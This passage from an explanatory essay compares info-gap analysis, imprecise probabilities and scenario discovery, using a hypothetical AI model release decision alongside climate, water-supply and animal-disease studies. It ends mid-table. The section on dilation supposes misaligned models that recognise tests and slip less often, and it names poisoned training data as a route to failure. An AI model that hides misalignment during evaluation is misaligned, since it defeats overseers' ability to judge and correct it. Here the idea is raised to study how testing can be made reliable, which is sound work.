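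The choice of scale can change the decision. In the release example, suppose the developer is also unsure about d, the share of unlisted failures that staging catches, and gives it a nominal value of 0.5. The horizon now has to combine errors in u and d. If each step outwards raises u by 0.01 and lowers d by 0.02, staged release stays within a limit of 8 for 7.6 steps. Full release doesn't depend on d and stays within the limit for 6 steps, so staged release is more robust. If each step lowers d by 0.1 instead, staged release stays within the limit for only 4.7 steps, and full release is more robust. The developer has no evidence about which scale is right.

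An analyst who calls a robustness of 0.102 comfortable because u could hardly be eleven times the estimate is judging likelihood. Info-gap theory assumes that analysts can't make such judgements. Hayes and colleagues think this contradiction leaves claims about the wisdom of a decision without a logical foundation. In practice the judgement is hard to avoid, and stating it openly, with reasons, does less harm than hiding it in the choice of scale.

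The philosopher Jan Sprenger views info-gap analysis more favorably. In *Environmental Risk Analysis* (2012), he discusses a decision about how to save the Sumatran rhino. Scientists compared captive breeding with moving the animals or creating a new reserve, using experts' estimates of the probability of each threat. In a simplified version of their figures, captive breeding has an expected score of 0.159 and a new reserve 0.086. Managers chose captive breeding, with disastrous results. Sprenger points to "demographic accidents" in the captive population, to which the plan was especially vulnerable.

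A group that included Ben-Haim later repeated the analysis with the info-gap method. Captive breeding came out best only if the original estimates were nearly right, and a new reserve did better with larger errors. Sprenger considers this an improvement on maximising the expected score, because it puts uncertainty about the estimates into the decision. But Sprenger accepts that the method tests sensitivity around the first estimate and can't protect against one that is grossly mistaken.

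The rhino case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group did the analysis after captive breeding had failed, and nobody knows whether managers at the time would have worried about errors large enough to change the ranking. The experts had also listed demographic accidents, with a probability of one half in the simplified figures. The case therefore shows how info-gap analysis can help when people have the wrong numbers for a danger they know about.

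### Can it represent an unlisted failure?

*Risk Analysis 101* criticizes a peer-reviewed article for proposing info-gap analysis as a way to deal with unknown unknowns. The criticism is largely justified, because every set in the analysis contains possible values of a quantity the analyst has already named. Widening the horizon adds more extreme values of that quantity but no new mechanisms.

As with scenario discovery, the analyst can use a stand-in such as u for the combined effect of unlisted failures. Info-gap analysis works fairly well with a stand-in because it doesn't require a probability distribution for u. In the release decision, even the nominal estimate of u doesn't affect the ranking of policies, so the developer only needs to know the level of u at which each policy fails.

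The developer can also avoid assuming that every unlisted failure causes a loss of 100. It can instead use x, the expected loss from unlisted failures before any safeguard stops them, which combines how often they happen with how much damage they do. The expected losses are 1 + x for full release, 2.4 + 0.5x for staged release and 8.2 + 0.1x for holding back. With a limit of 8, full release is acceptable up to x = 7 and staged release up to x = 11.2. The nominal value of x is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so staged release stays acceptable even if unlisted failures are eleven times as harmful as the developer guessed, whether because they are more frequent or because each one is worse. Unlike most of the methods described so far, this works without the damage estimate missing from Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

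However, the stand-in has the same limits here as in scenario discovery, and allowing for errors in d as well would again require choosing a scale.

Info-gap's nested sets can contain whole curves as well as single numbers, and Ben-Haim uses sets of curves to represent doubt about the tails of a distribution. Suppose a device fails if its stiffness is more than three standard deviations above the average. Under a bell curve, the probability of failure is about 0.135 percent. But that figure could be wrong, because the engineer trusts the curve only within three standard deviations of the average and doesn't know its shape beyond them.

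Robustness rises as the engineer accepts a higher probability of failure, and it becomes infinite at 0.27 percent. The trusted middle of the curve contains 99.73 percent of the probability, so the two tails together contain 0.27 percent. Even if all of that moved to the dangerous side, the device would meet the requirement. But a manufacturing fault that nobody had thought of could make many more devices too stiff, which would move probability out of the middle of the curve. No set in the family allows for this, however far the horizon extends, so a device with infinite robustness could still fail far more often than 0.27 percent of the time.

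Ben-Haim also describes a non-mathematical version of the method, which may be more useful against unlisted failures. The analyst judges a system by five qualities: how quickly it recovers, whether it has alternatives to fall back on, how fast people can modify it, how well it adapts over the long term, and how widely its designers have looked for relevant factors. His example is nuclear weapons, which detonate only after several independent actions, such as removing pins, entering codes and turning keys. These requirements protect against many kinds of accident, including some that nobody has described. However, a single safety device that sticks can prevent the weapon from working in wartime.

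An AI developer can improve several of these qualities without knowing what will go wrong. If a failure takes days to do its damage, a developer that can withdraw a model within an hour is better placed than one that needs a week. But to express that advantage as a larger ĥ, the developer would need a model of how such failures spread, and so would have to describe them after all.

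## What can imprecise probabilities say when some outcomes are unknown?

Info-gap analysis makes no use of the developer's 18 clean deployments. Imprecise probabilities can use them without turning weak evidence into a single number. An imprecise probability is a range or, more exactly, a set of probability distributions that the evidence allows. The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. With 𝒫 for the set,

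$$\underline P(A)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\,p(A),\qquad \overline P(A)=\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\,p(A)=1-\underline P(\text{not }A)$$

If the lower probability of a deployment without a failure is 0.9, for example, the upper probability of a failure is 0.1.

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, which gave the field its name, explained lower and upper probabilities in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the event happens. The lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone whose range is 0.1 to 0.6 won't trade at any price between 10 and 60 cents. Someone whose range is 0 to 1 won't trade at all, which is how the theory represents complete ignorance.

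The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set of probability functions to a committee. Each member has exact probabilities for everything and revises them by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives, and the range shows how far the members disagree. The committee's opinions contain more information than the ranges. For a coin of unknown bias, heads and tails each have a range of 0 to 1, but each member's probabilities for the two add up to 1.

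A range for u also differs from a probability distribution over u, because a range doesn't determine an average value of u. A developer who thinks all values between 0 and 0.1 are equally likely will choose exactly as if u were 0.05, since expected losses depend only on the average.

### The partly seen die

Some analysts want to use ranges of this kind for AI. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, since only two are known to be blank, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

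Belief measures the evidence for something, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory behind these terms in the 1960s and 1970s. For the die, belief and plausibility are the lower and upper probability. Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail when an analyst combines conflicting evidence.

Belief in an event and belief in its opposite need not add up to 1. If a witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses someone of murder, the belief in guilt is 0.8, but the belief in innocence is 0, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Lohn writes such judgements as three numbers that add up to 1: confidence that a catastrophe will happen (C), confidence that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, these numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

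This helps with unlisted failures because "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" cover every possibility, so nobody has to list the ways a catastrophe could happen. An expert can also assign some weight to ignorance instead of dividing all of it between the two outcomes. The expert still has to choose how much weight ignorance gets, and Lohn accepts that this is as much an attempt to quantify the unknowable as giving a probability is.

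Lohn applies the idea to a study in which a group worried about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 and a group of skeptics put it at 0.001. A probability of 0.25 might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], from someone who thinks they know enough to judge, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone who knows almost nothing. The two groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts this, because the worried group also found the arguments for catastrophe more persuasive.

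Lohn converts the three numbers to a probability with C/(C + N), which ignores I. This seems wrong when ignorance is large. For an expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, [0.01, 0, 0.99], the formula gives a probability of 100 percent. But Lohn's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that officials who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and against it.

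### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15 percent confident of an AI catastrophe and another is 20 percent confident. Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying each of the first expert's three weights by each of the second's:

- If both weights are on the same outcome, the product goes to that outcome.
- If one is on an outcome and the other on ignorance, the product also goes to that outcome.
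- If both are on ignorance, the product stays there.
- If one is on catastrophe and the other on no catastrophe, the product counts as conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up everything else to add up to 1. A variant called Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material and drawn different conclusions, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of their matching weights and rescales the results. The answer depends heavily on what the experts meant by the other 85 and 80 percent:

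| Meaning of the remaining weight | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
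| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The combined belief varies about tenfold even though the experts' headline figures stay the same. Pooling is probably the better choice for AI, where experts mostly read the same papers and each other's work. Treating them as independent would make a widely shared opinion look like a large body of evidence.

Dempster's rule can also give badly wrong results when the possible outcomes include a catch-all. Suppose two experts predict the cause of the next serious AI accident. One gives 99 percent to theft of a model, the other gives 99 percent to sabotage by a model, and each gives the remaining 1 percent to "something else". The only answer that both allow is "something else", so Dempster's rule gives it 100 percent, although both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives it a belief of 0.01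 percent and leaves the rest as ignorance, which is much more sensible. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh used an example like this to criticise Dempster's rule, and Lohn acknowledges that such paradoxes are a shortcoming.

### Categories nobody listed in advance

The weights in Lohn's examples come from experts' judgement. Walley (1996) proposed a method that uses counts instead, for cases where nobody knows what outcomes are possible. In the standard example, marbles of unknown colours are drawn from a closed bag. In *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Bernard (2006) supposes that six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and asks for the probability that a later draw will be red.

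A common Bayesian method adds one imaginary marble of each possible colour to the count. With one red marble in six draws and the categories "red" and "not red", the probability of red is (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 0.25. With four possible colours it is 0.2, and with ten it is 0.125. The draws are the same each time, so the differences come only from how the analyst lists the colours. Walley's principle is that the answer should not depend on that list.

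The imprecise Dirichlet model, named after a family of probability distributions, follows this principle. It adds a fixed number s of imaginary observations but doesn't say what they are. If an event has occurred a times in N observations, and a share t of the imaginary observations are also of that type, its probability on the next trial is (a + st)/(N + s). Letting t take every value between 0 and 1 gives the range

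$$\frac{a}{N+s}\;\le\;P\;\le\;\frac{a+s}{N+s}$$

With s = 2, Lee calculates a range of 0.125 to 0.375 for red, however many colours there are. Before anyone has drawn a marble, the range for every colour is 0 to 1.

The probability of an event that has never occurred ranges from 0 to s/(N + s). For the developer with 18 clean deployments and s = 2, u therefore lies between 0 and 2/20, or 0.1. This improves on Turing and Good's method, which put the chance of a surprise at zero. The upper limit is lower than the zero-failure bound of 0.153 because it measures a different quantity, the highest average value of u that any distribution in the set allows.

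The limit of 0.1 covers all unlisted failures together, however many kinds there are. Any single kind that has never happened has the same limit, so dividing the catch-all into a hundred named failures doesn't raise the total. It would if assessors gave every entry at least 1 percent. But the model also gives a ridiculous failure the same upper probability as a likely one if neither has happened. It uses only counts, so it can't use evidence that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability or that its containment works.

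The analyst also has to choose s. According to Bernard, the model learns too quickly as s approaches zero and learns nothing as s grows without limit. At the first extreme, a single clean deployment would be enough to treat failure as impossible. Most applications set s to 1 or 2. *Learning from multinomial data*, by Coolen and Augustin, presents a rival method that also gives lower and upper probabilities without assuming the number of categories. It distinguishes new categories defined in advance from new categories in general, much as risk assessors distinguish imagined failures from unimagined ones.

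### Choosing with a range

Choosing a policy from a range of probabilities requires a decision rule. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a cautious one, maxmin expected utility, which applies Wald's maximin rule to expected utility. It finds each option's lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then picks the option for which that figure is highest.

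This rule can justify a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Both are reasonable under maxmin because the worst-case probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

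The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule. An option is E-admissible if at least one distribution in the set makes it the best choice. The decision-maker rejects all other options and uses their own values to choose among the E-admissible ones.

For the release decision, the worst expected loss is the one at the upper limit on u:

| s | Upper limit on u | Full release | Staged release | Holding back |
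|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 11 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 10.0 |

With s = 2, holding back is not E-admissible, because it is the best option only when u is above 0.145. Full and staged release are both E-admissible, and staged release is the maxmin choice, with a worst expected loss of 7.4. With s = 4, all three options are E-admissible, and holding back is the maxmin choice, with a worst expected loss of about 10.0.

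The maxmin choice changes from full to staged release at an s of about 0.5, and from staged release to holding back at about 3. The evidence is the same throughout, so s partly replaces the catch-all's starting probability as an assumption that affects the decision. But s is easier to handle, because a regulator could fix one value for every company before seeing any company's record, and everyone could then work out how much experience a release needs. With s = 2, maxmin would favour full release after 70 clean deployments. That is fewer than the 106 needed to show with 95 percent confidence that u is below 0.028, because the average of u can be below 0.028 while u has a fair chance of being higher.

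Maxmin can increase the developer's loss if the worst case is wrong. Suppose u is really 0.01. With s = 2, the developer chooses a staged release and loses 2.9, compared with 2 under full release. With s = 4, the developer holds back and loses 8.3.

### If the record may be wrong

The imprecise Dirichlet model assumes that people record every outcome correctly. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) show in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* that if there is any chance of a failure being recorded as a clean result, the upper limit on u stays at 1 however many clean deployments there are.

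This happens because the set includes distributions that initially make it almost certain that every deployment fails. Under those distributions, a clean record most likely means that everyone missed the failures. In one of their examples, with 35 observations and a 20 percent error rate, almost every distribution in the set gives one particular outcome a probability of about 0.34. That probability rises to 1 only for distributions that initially put it above 99.999 percent.

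The analyst can restore a useful limit by excluding such distributions, but then has to decide which ones are too extreme. It is simpler to apply the original model only to recorded failures. With s = 2, the probability of a recorded failure is at most 0.1. If people notice half of all failures, u is at most 0.2, and holding back has the lowest worst-case expected loss (10.2, against 12.4 for staged release). The developer's doubts about monitoring can therefore change the decision as much as the choice of s can.

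### Climate tipping points

Coastal planners use ranges for sea-level rise, and climate scientists have also given ranges for events much harder to model. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked experts how likely five such events were to become unavoidable under low, medium or high warming up to 2200. The events were a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions.

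The experts answered a computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006. For each event, they said whether it was more likely than not to happen, crossed out the verbal descriptions of likelihood that they couldn't accept, and gave cautious lower and upper probabilities. The program checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them later. Of the 52 who took part, 43 gave ranges and nine declined.

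The ranges were wide, and a third of them covered at least half of the distance from 0 to 1. Kriegler and colleagues had no good way to weight the experts, so they let the weights vary and kept the most extreme results. Even so, the probability of triggering at least one of the five events was no lower than 0.16 if the world warmed by 2 to 4°C relative to 2000, and no lower than 0.56 if it warmed by more than 4°C. With equal weights, the lower bounds were 0.36 and 0.69. The upper bounds were practically 1, so they were uninformative.

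The lower bounds were still useful because they showed that the experts did not regard these events as remote. By comparison, one economic model of the time gave only a 1.2 percent probability to a catastrophic loss at 2.5°C of warming and 6.8 percent at 6°C. The comparison is loose, since nobody knew how much economic damage the tipping points would do.

The experts who volunteered may have been more worried than other scientists, and asking about an event can make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues argue that probability ranges reduce the second problem, because an expert can express concern with a high upper bound and doubt with a lower bound of zero. The experts set the lower bound at zero in 71 percent of cases for low warming, 33 percent for medium and 10 percent for high.

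A lower bound of this kind holds even if the list of events is incomplete. If the probability of at least one of five listed events is at least 0.16, the probability of at least one event, listed or not, is also at least 0.16. An upper bound requires a complete list. AI experts could therefore use the dangers they know about to set a valid lower bound on total risk, provided they judge those dangers soundly. This would be enough to justify some precautions, but it couldn't show that a model is safe to release.

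### Should a rational person have exact probabilities?

Some philosophers think probability ranges are a mistake. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, even though this seems absurd, because no good rule connects ranges to choices.

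The argument uses two bets. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow is 10 to 80 percent. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know you will be offered A and then B, and will learn nothing in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both would be irrational. But the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10, so a permissive rule such as Levi's allows you to refuse each bet, and therefore both.

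Elga considers several fixes. You could treat your range as its midpoint, 45 percent, but that would give you an exact price for every bet and little reason to object to exact probabilities. You could also adopt a rule that anyone who refuses A must accept B. But B offers the same money at the same odds whether or not you were offered A, so Elga sees no reason the earlier refusal should matter.

The argument fails against maxmin, as Elga later conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A person who follows maxmin and thinks ahead knows that if they accept A, they will also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B and gain nothing, so they accept A. Chandler, among other philosophers, pointed this out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele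 (2014) go further and defend rules that permit, but do not require, a person to refuse both bets.

Developers should judge related decisions together. A developer who considers two safeguards separately might reject each because of its own worst case, even if the two would cover each other's weaknesses. Elga's conclusion would in any case do little for the release decision, because Elga accepts that the same evidence may allow more than one exact probability. A developer who puts u at exactly 0.01 and one who puts it at exactly 0.05 would both satisfy the requirement but choose different policies.

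### When evidence widens the range

New evidence can make a range of probabilities wider, which philosophers call dilation. In an example from Roger White, someone writes a statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. They paint over the heads and tails markings and toss the coin. You know nothing about the statement, so your probability for it is 0 to 1. Before you see how the coin landed, your probability of heads is one half. You then see the statement facing up, so the coin landed heads if and only if the statement is true, and your probability of heads becomes 0 to 1 too. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up.

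Tests of AI models could have this effect. In an example with invented figures, a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. An aligned model makes a small slip in half of all tests. Nobody knows whether misaligned models are clumsy, and slip 90 percent of the time, or are good at recognising tests, and slip only 10 percent of the time. If the model slips, the probability that it is misaligned is 17 percent if misaligned models are clumsy and 2 percent if they are good at recognising tests. If it doesn't slip, the two figures are swapped. Either result turns a probability of exactly 10 percent into a range of 2 to 17 percent.

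Under maxmin, this can discourage testing. Suppose the developer will release the model only if the upper probability of misalignment is below 12 percent. The developer knows in advance that it will release the model if it skips the test and hold it back if it runs the test, whatever the result. A developer who wants to release therefore has a reason to skip the test, and might even pay to do so. Elga's correction mentions this feature of maxmin, which seems a more serious problem for AI oversight than the two bets.

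Defenders reply that the evidence in such cases is relevant and that people disagree only about which conclusion it supports. In the committee's terms, every member learns something from the test, but some become more worried and others less. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether a different updating rule, or a limit on which sets of probabilities are reasonable, would avoid the problem. For AI tests, a more direct remedy is to find out what a result means before relying on it. Developers can deliberately train misaligned models, as Anthropic has done, and see whether they slip more or less often than other models. A regulator can also require the test, so that a developer gains nothing by avoiding it.

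### Ranges that never narrow

A range can also be too wide to learn from. Suppose an analyst has no idea whether a containment system works and allows every starting probability from 0 to 1. A test then gives a result that is ten times more likely if the system works than if it doesn't. A starting probability of 0.1 percent that the system works rises only to about 1 percent, and smaller starting probabilities stay even closer to 0. The range remains 0 to 1 unless the evidence is conclusive, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

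Walley was not troubled by this problem because he thought someone who claims to know nothing can't expect to learn much. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids it by giving every distribution in the set the weight of only s imaginary observations. Its probability range for the next outcome also starts at 0 to 1, but a few dozen real observations outweigh the imaginary ones as long as the record is reliable.

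A fairly wide range can still settle a decision if the best policy is the same at every value in it. The range of 0 to 0.1 for u extends to ten times the developer's best guess of 0.01, yet it rules out holding back.

If it does, the evidence doesn't determine the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this result because ranges are supposed to show when options can't be compared. But the developer still has to do something, and a company that wants to release its model will probably pick the most convenient option the rule allows. Levi's rule is therefore a good way for an analyst to report what the evidence supports, but a poor rule for a regulator to enforce unless the regulator also says in advance how to choose among the remaining options.

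### Thinking of something new

All these methods take the list of possibilities as fixed, even if its last entry is "something else". The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for what should happen when the list grows. Under their rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, a person who becomes aware of a new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion. If P is the old probability, P′ the new one, and A and B are two old possibilities,

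$$\frac{P'(A)}{P'(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

For example, if the food inspector described earlier gives contaminated test strips a probability of 1 percent, each kind of kitchen should get 49.5 percent. But like Lindley's treatment of the catch-all, the rule covers only the old possibilities. It doesn't determine whether contamination should get 1 percent or 30 percent.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object in *Beyond Uncertainty* that even the ratios should sometimes change, because a new possibility can be a reason to rethink the old ones. Suppose a developer thinks that theft of a model and sabotage by a model are equally likely, and then realises that someone could plant hidden instructions in the training data. This new route to failure may also make sabotage seem likelier than theft, because it suggests that the developer knows less about the model's behaviour than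 it thought. When an AI developer finds a new danger, it should therefore review the old entries on its list as well as add the new one.

Some people go much further and argue that the unknown effects of our actions make the relevant probabilities so imprecise that an impartial altruist has no reason to prefer any action to another. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares the title of Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses this argument because probabilities should be exact. Requiring exact probabilities would remove the imprecision, but it wouldn't make an exact number for "something else" any better founded. The original argument is still too strong for decisions like the developer's, where a range of 0 to 0.1 rules out one of the options.

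In a 2017 paper, Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. If such a person's choices are consistent enough, an observer can infer the probability they assign to a discovery and how good or bad they expect it to be. This shows that a rational person can put numbers on a catch-all, including the damage that Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row leaves blank. But these numbers measure only the person's attitudes. If a company releases a model early, an observer could infer how little the company fears an unlisted failure, but not how likely the failure is or how much it would harm everyone else.

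## Do the three methods recommend the same decision?

Nobody appears to have applied scenario discovery, info-gap analysis and imprecise probabilities to the same problem. Several studies have compared two of them, or one with a closely related method, with mixed results.

### Emissions and London's water

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, compared info-gap analysis with robust decision making (RDM), the procedure that includes scenario discovery. They applied both methods to choosing a path for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might change abruptly at an unknown threshold. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. The team notes that the methods take their steps in different orders, treat gains and losses differently, and make different use of vague information about probabilities. Each method had an experienced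 user on the team, since Jim Hall had published on info-gap analysis and Robert Lempert had helped develop RDM.

Sniedovich reviewed a draft of this study in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). The draft compared four strategies across 2,662 possible futures, using an economic model in which the Atlantic overturning circulation could collapse. Sniedovich objects that a computer could easily check every strategy in every future, so there was no reason to search outwards from an estimate. This objection seems right. Sniedovich also points out that Hall assumed in an earlier paper that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate, a judgement about probability that info-gap analysis is supposed to avoid.

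Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013) compared the same two methods on London's water supply. They considered 20 portfolios of new infrastructure under uncertain future river flows, demand and energy prices. At first the methods recommended different portfolios. One possible reason is that an info-gap analysis may worsen every uncertain quantity at the same time. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues point out in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management* that this skips many combinations, such as a dry future with low demand.

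### Why info-gap analysis chose a reservoir

Roach and colleagues tried to fix this problem in their own study, which covered 50 years of water supply in north Sussex, England. They combined 72 scenarios for river flow with four for demand, which gave 288 futures. A plan succeeded in a future if the risk of a shortage was no worse than over the previous 50 years.

Researchers compared info-gap analysis with robust optimisation. In robust optimisation, an algorithm designs plans, tests each one in all 288 futures and keeps those that succeed most often for their cost. For the info-gap analysis, the researchers generated 28,000 plans at random and ranked the futures by severity. For each plan, they started from the middle of the ranking, moved to neighbouring futures for as long as the plan succeeded, and counted the successes.

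Info-gap analysis produced more expensive plans than robust optimisation at every level of robustness. Its plans often included a large new reservoir, due in 2015 at a capital cost of £47.8 million. The robust optimisation plans usually began with a £36.7 million wastewater reuse scheme and added smaller projects later.

Roach and colleagues attribute the difference to a blocking effect. One future might have an early water shortage, and another a larger total shortage that comes later. A plan that adds water slowly fails in the first future but works in the second. Because the second ranks as more severe, the info-gap search stops at the first failure and never counts the second future in the plan's favor.

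The starting point mattered less than Sniedovich's criticism suggests. When the researchers started from milder or more severe futures, the best plans stayed much the same, especially at high levels of robustness. How they ordered the futures mattered more. AI developers would also have trouble ordering futures, since there is no obvious way to decide whether a future with many small failures is further from today than one with a single large failure.

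### Testing imported animals

The closest comparison involving imprecise probabilities is in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011), which is about how many animals customs officials should test in an imported herd of 250. Testing gets more expensive with each animal, and a missed infection costs 10 million units. If a test is positive, officials destroy the herd, which costs 100,000. The main unknown is the probability that any one animal has a disease.

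| Method | Main assumption | Animals to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian analysis | Infection probability averages 0.0016 | 10 |
| Info-gap analysis | An expected cost of up to 3 million is acceptable | 10 |
| Imprecise probabilities, maxmin rule | Infection probability is between 0 and 0.00148 | 10 |
| Imprecise probabilities, maximality rule | The same range | Any number from 1 to 10 |

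Maximality rejects an option only if a single other option does better under every distribution in the set. Like Levi's rule, it can leave several options open.

Troffaes and Gosling prove that info-gap analysis and maxmin choose the same option if the limit on loss equals the lowest worst-case loss that any option can achieve, and if that loss keeps rising as the range widens. When these conditions fail, either method can fail to single out an obviously better option. If two options lose nothing within the current range but only one would still lose nothing in a wider range, maxmin can't separate them, while info-gap analysis picks the more robust one. If losses jump suddenly, info-gap analysis can treat two options as equal even though one always loses less.

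Both methods are the same calculation under these conditions, so their agreement on a release plan gives a developer less confirmation than it seems to.

The methods also agreed about a quantity that someone had already identified. Troffaes and Gosling mention that UK government experts had estimated the costs of animal diseases in 2009. Much of the uncertainty came from a possible outbreak of an unknown disease, which could cost from £0.5 billion to £6 billion. The comparison fixed the cost of an outbreak to keep the model simple, so it doesn't show whether the methods would agree about an unknown disease that could cost that much.

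Shortridge, Aven and Guikema (2017), in *Risk assessment under deep uncertainty*, compared RDM with probability bounds (a relative of imprecise probabilities) and with a qualitative method that rates the strength of the knowledge behind an assessment. They found that the three methods sometimes had different implications for a decision.

### Six measures of robustness

Analysts who use the same model and futures can still rank plans differently, because "robust" has several definitions. Herman and colleagues (2015) found this when they applied robustness measures from different methods to the same water plans. McPhail and colleagues (2018) explained when such measures are likely to disagree. Some measures use a plan's own results, while others use regret, which is how much worse the plan does than the best plan for that future. Measures also differ in how cautious they are and in whether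 they score plans higher for good results or for steady ones.

To illustrate this with the hypothetical release decision, we assume that u, the probability of an unlisted failure, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2, and that staging catches half of the unlisted failures.

| Measure | Full release | Staged release | Holding back | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of futures with a loss of at most 3 | 10% | 6% | 0% | Full release |
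| Share of futures with a loss of at most 8 | 35% | 56% | 0% | Staged release |
| Share of futures with a loss of at most 10 | 45% | 76% | 90% | Holding back |
| Average loss | 11 | 7.4 | 9.2 | Staged release |
| Largest loss | 21 | 12.4 | 10.2 | Holding back |
| Largest regret | 10.8 | 2.2 | 7.2 | Staged release |

Each policy is the most robust by at least one measure. Staged release has the smallest regret because it is never far behind the best policy, although it is the best only for intermediate values of u. A company that wanted full release could truthfully report that it was the policy most likely to keep losses at or below 3.

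Climate economists have found similar effects. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) ranked climate policies by several decision criteria. Limiting warming to 2°C was consistent with some of them, but not with the usual method of maximising expected utility. Attitudes to uncertainty mattered as much as the discount factor, the weight given to the future, which economists argue about far more. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) found that a decision-maker who wants to avoid regret should cut emissions faster than one who maximises the expected outcome, because doing too little could have much worse consequences than doing too much.

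### One choice in three forms

With the settings used earlier, the three methods give these results for the release decision:

| Method | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario discovery | u from 0 to 0.2, d from 0 to 1, loss limit of 10 | Staged release does poorly if u is above 0.1 and d is below 0.5 |
| Info-gap analysis | Nominal estimate of 0.01, loss limit of 8 | Staged release is the most robust and tolerates u up to 0.112 |
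| Imprecise probabilities | 18 clean deployments, s = 2 | u is at most 0.1, and maxmin favours staged release |

These results are consistent with each other, but only for these settings. A range for u that stops at 0.05, a loss limit of 3 or an s of 4 would each change the answer.

The settings are also closely related. Maxmin chooses the same policy as an info-gap analysis if the upper limit on u is the highest u that this policy tolerates, which happens when s = 18u/(1 − u):

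| Loss limit | Highest u the best policy tolerates | Equivalent s | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | Full release |
| 5 | 0.052 | 1.0 | Staged release |
| 8 | 0.112 | 2.3 | Staged release |
| 10 | 0.18 | 4.0 | Holding back |

A developer who accepts a loss of up to 8 will therefore make the same choice as one who sets s to 2.3. In scenario discovery, the upper limit of the sampled range affects the decision in much the same way. With d fixed at 0.5, a developer who samples u only up to 0.112 will find no scenario in which staged release loses more than 8.

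But choosing s means deciding how much to trust a short record, while choosing a loss limit means deciding how much harm is acceptable. An info-gap analysis can therefore make a question about evidence look like one about values. A regulator who sets the limit at 10 because the public will tolerate that much harm makes the same decision as one who thinks unlisted failures might happen 18 percent of the time, and may not notice that the two are equivalent.

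### What each method needs and how to bend it

| | Scenario discovery | Info-gap analysis | Imprecise probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
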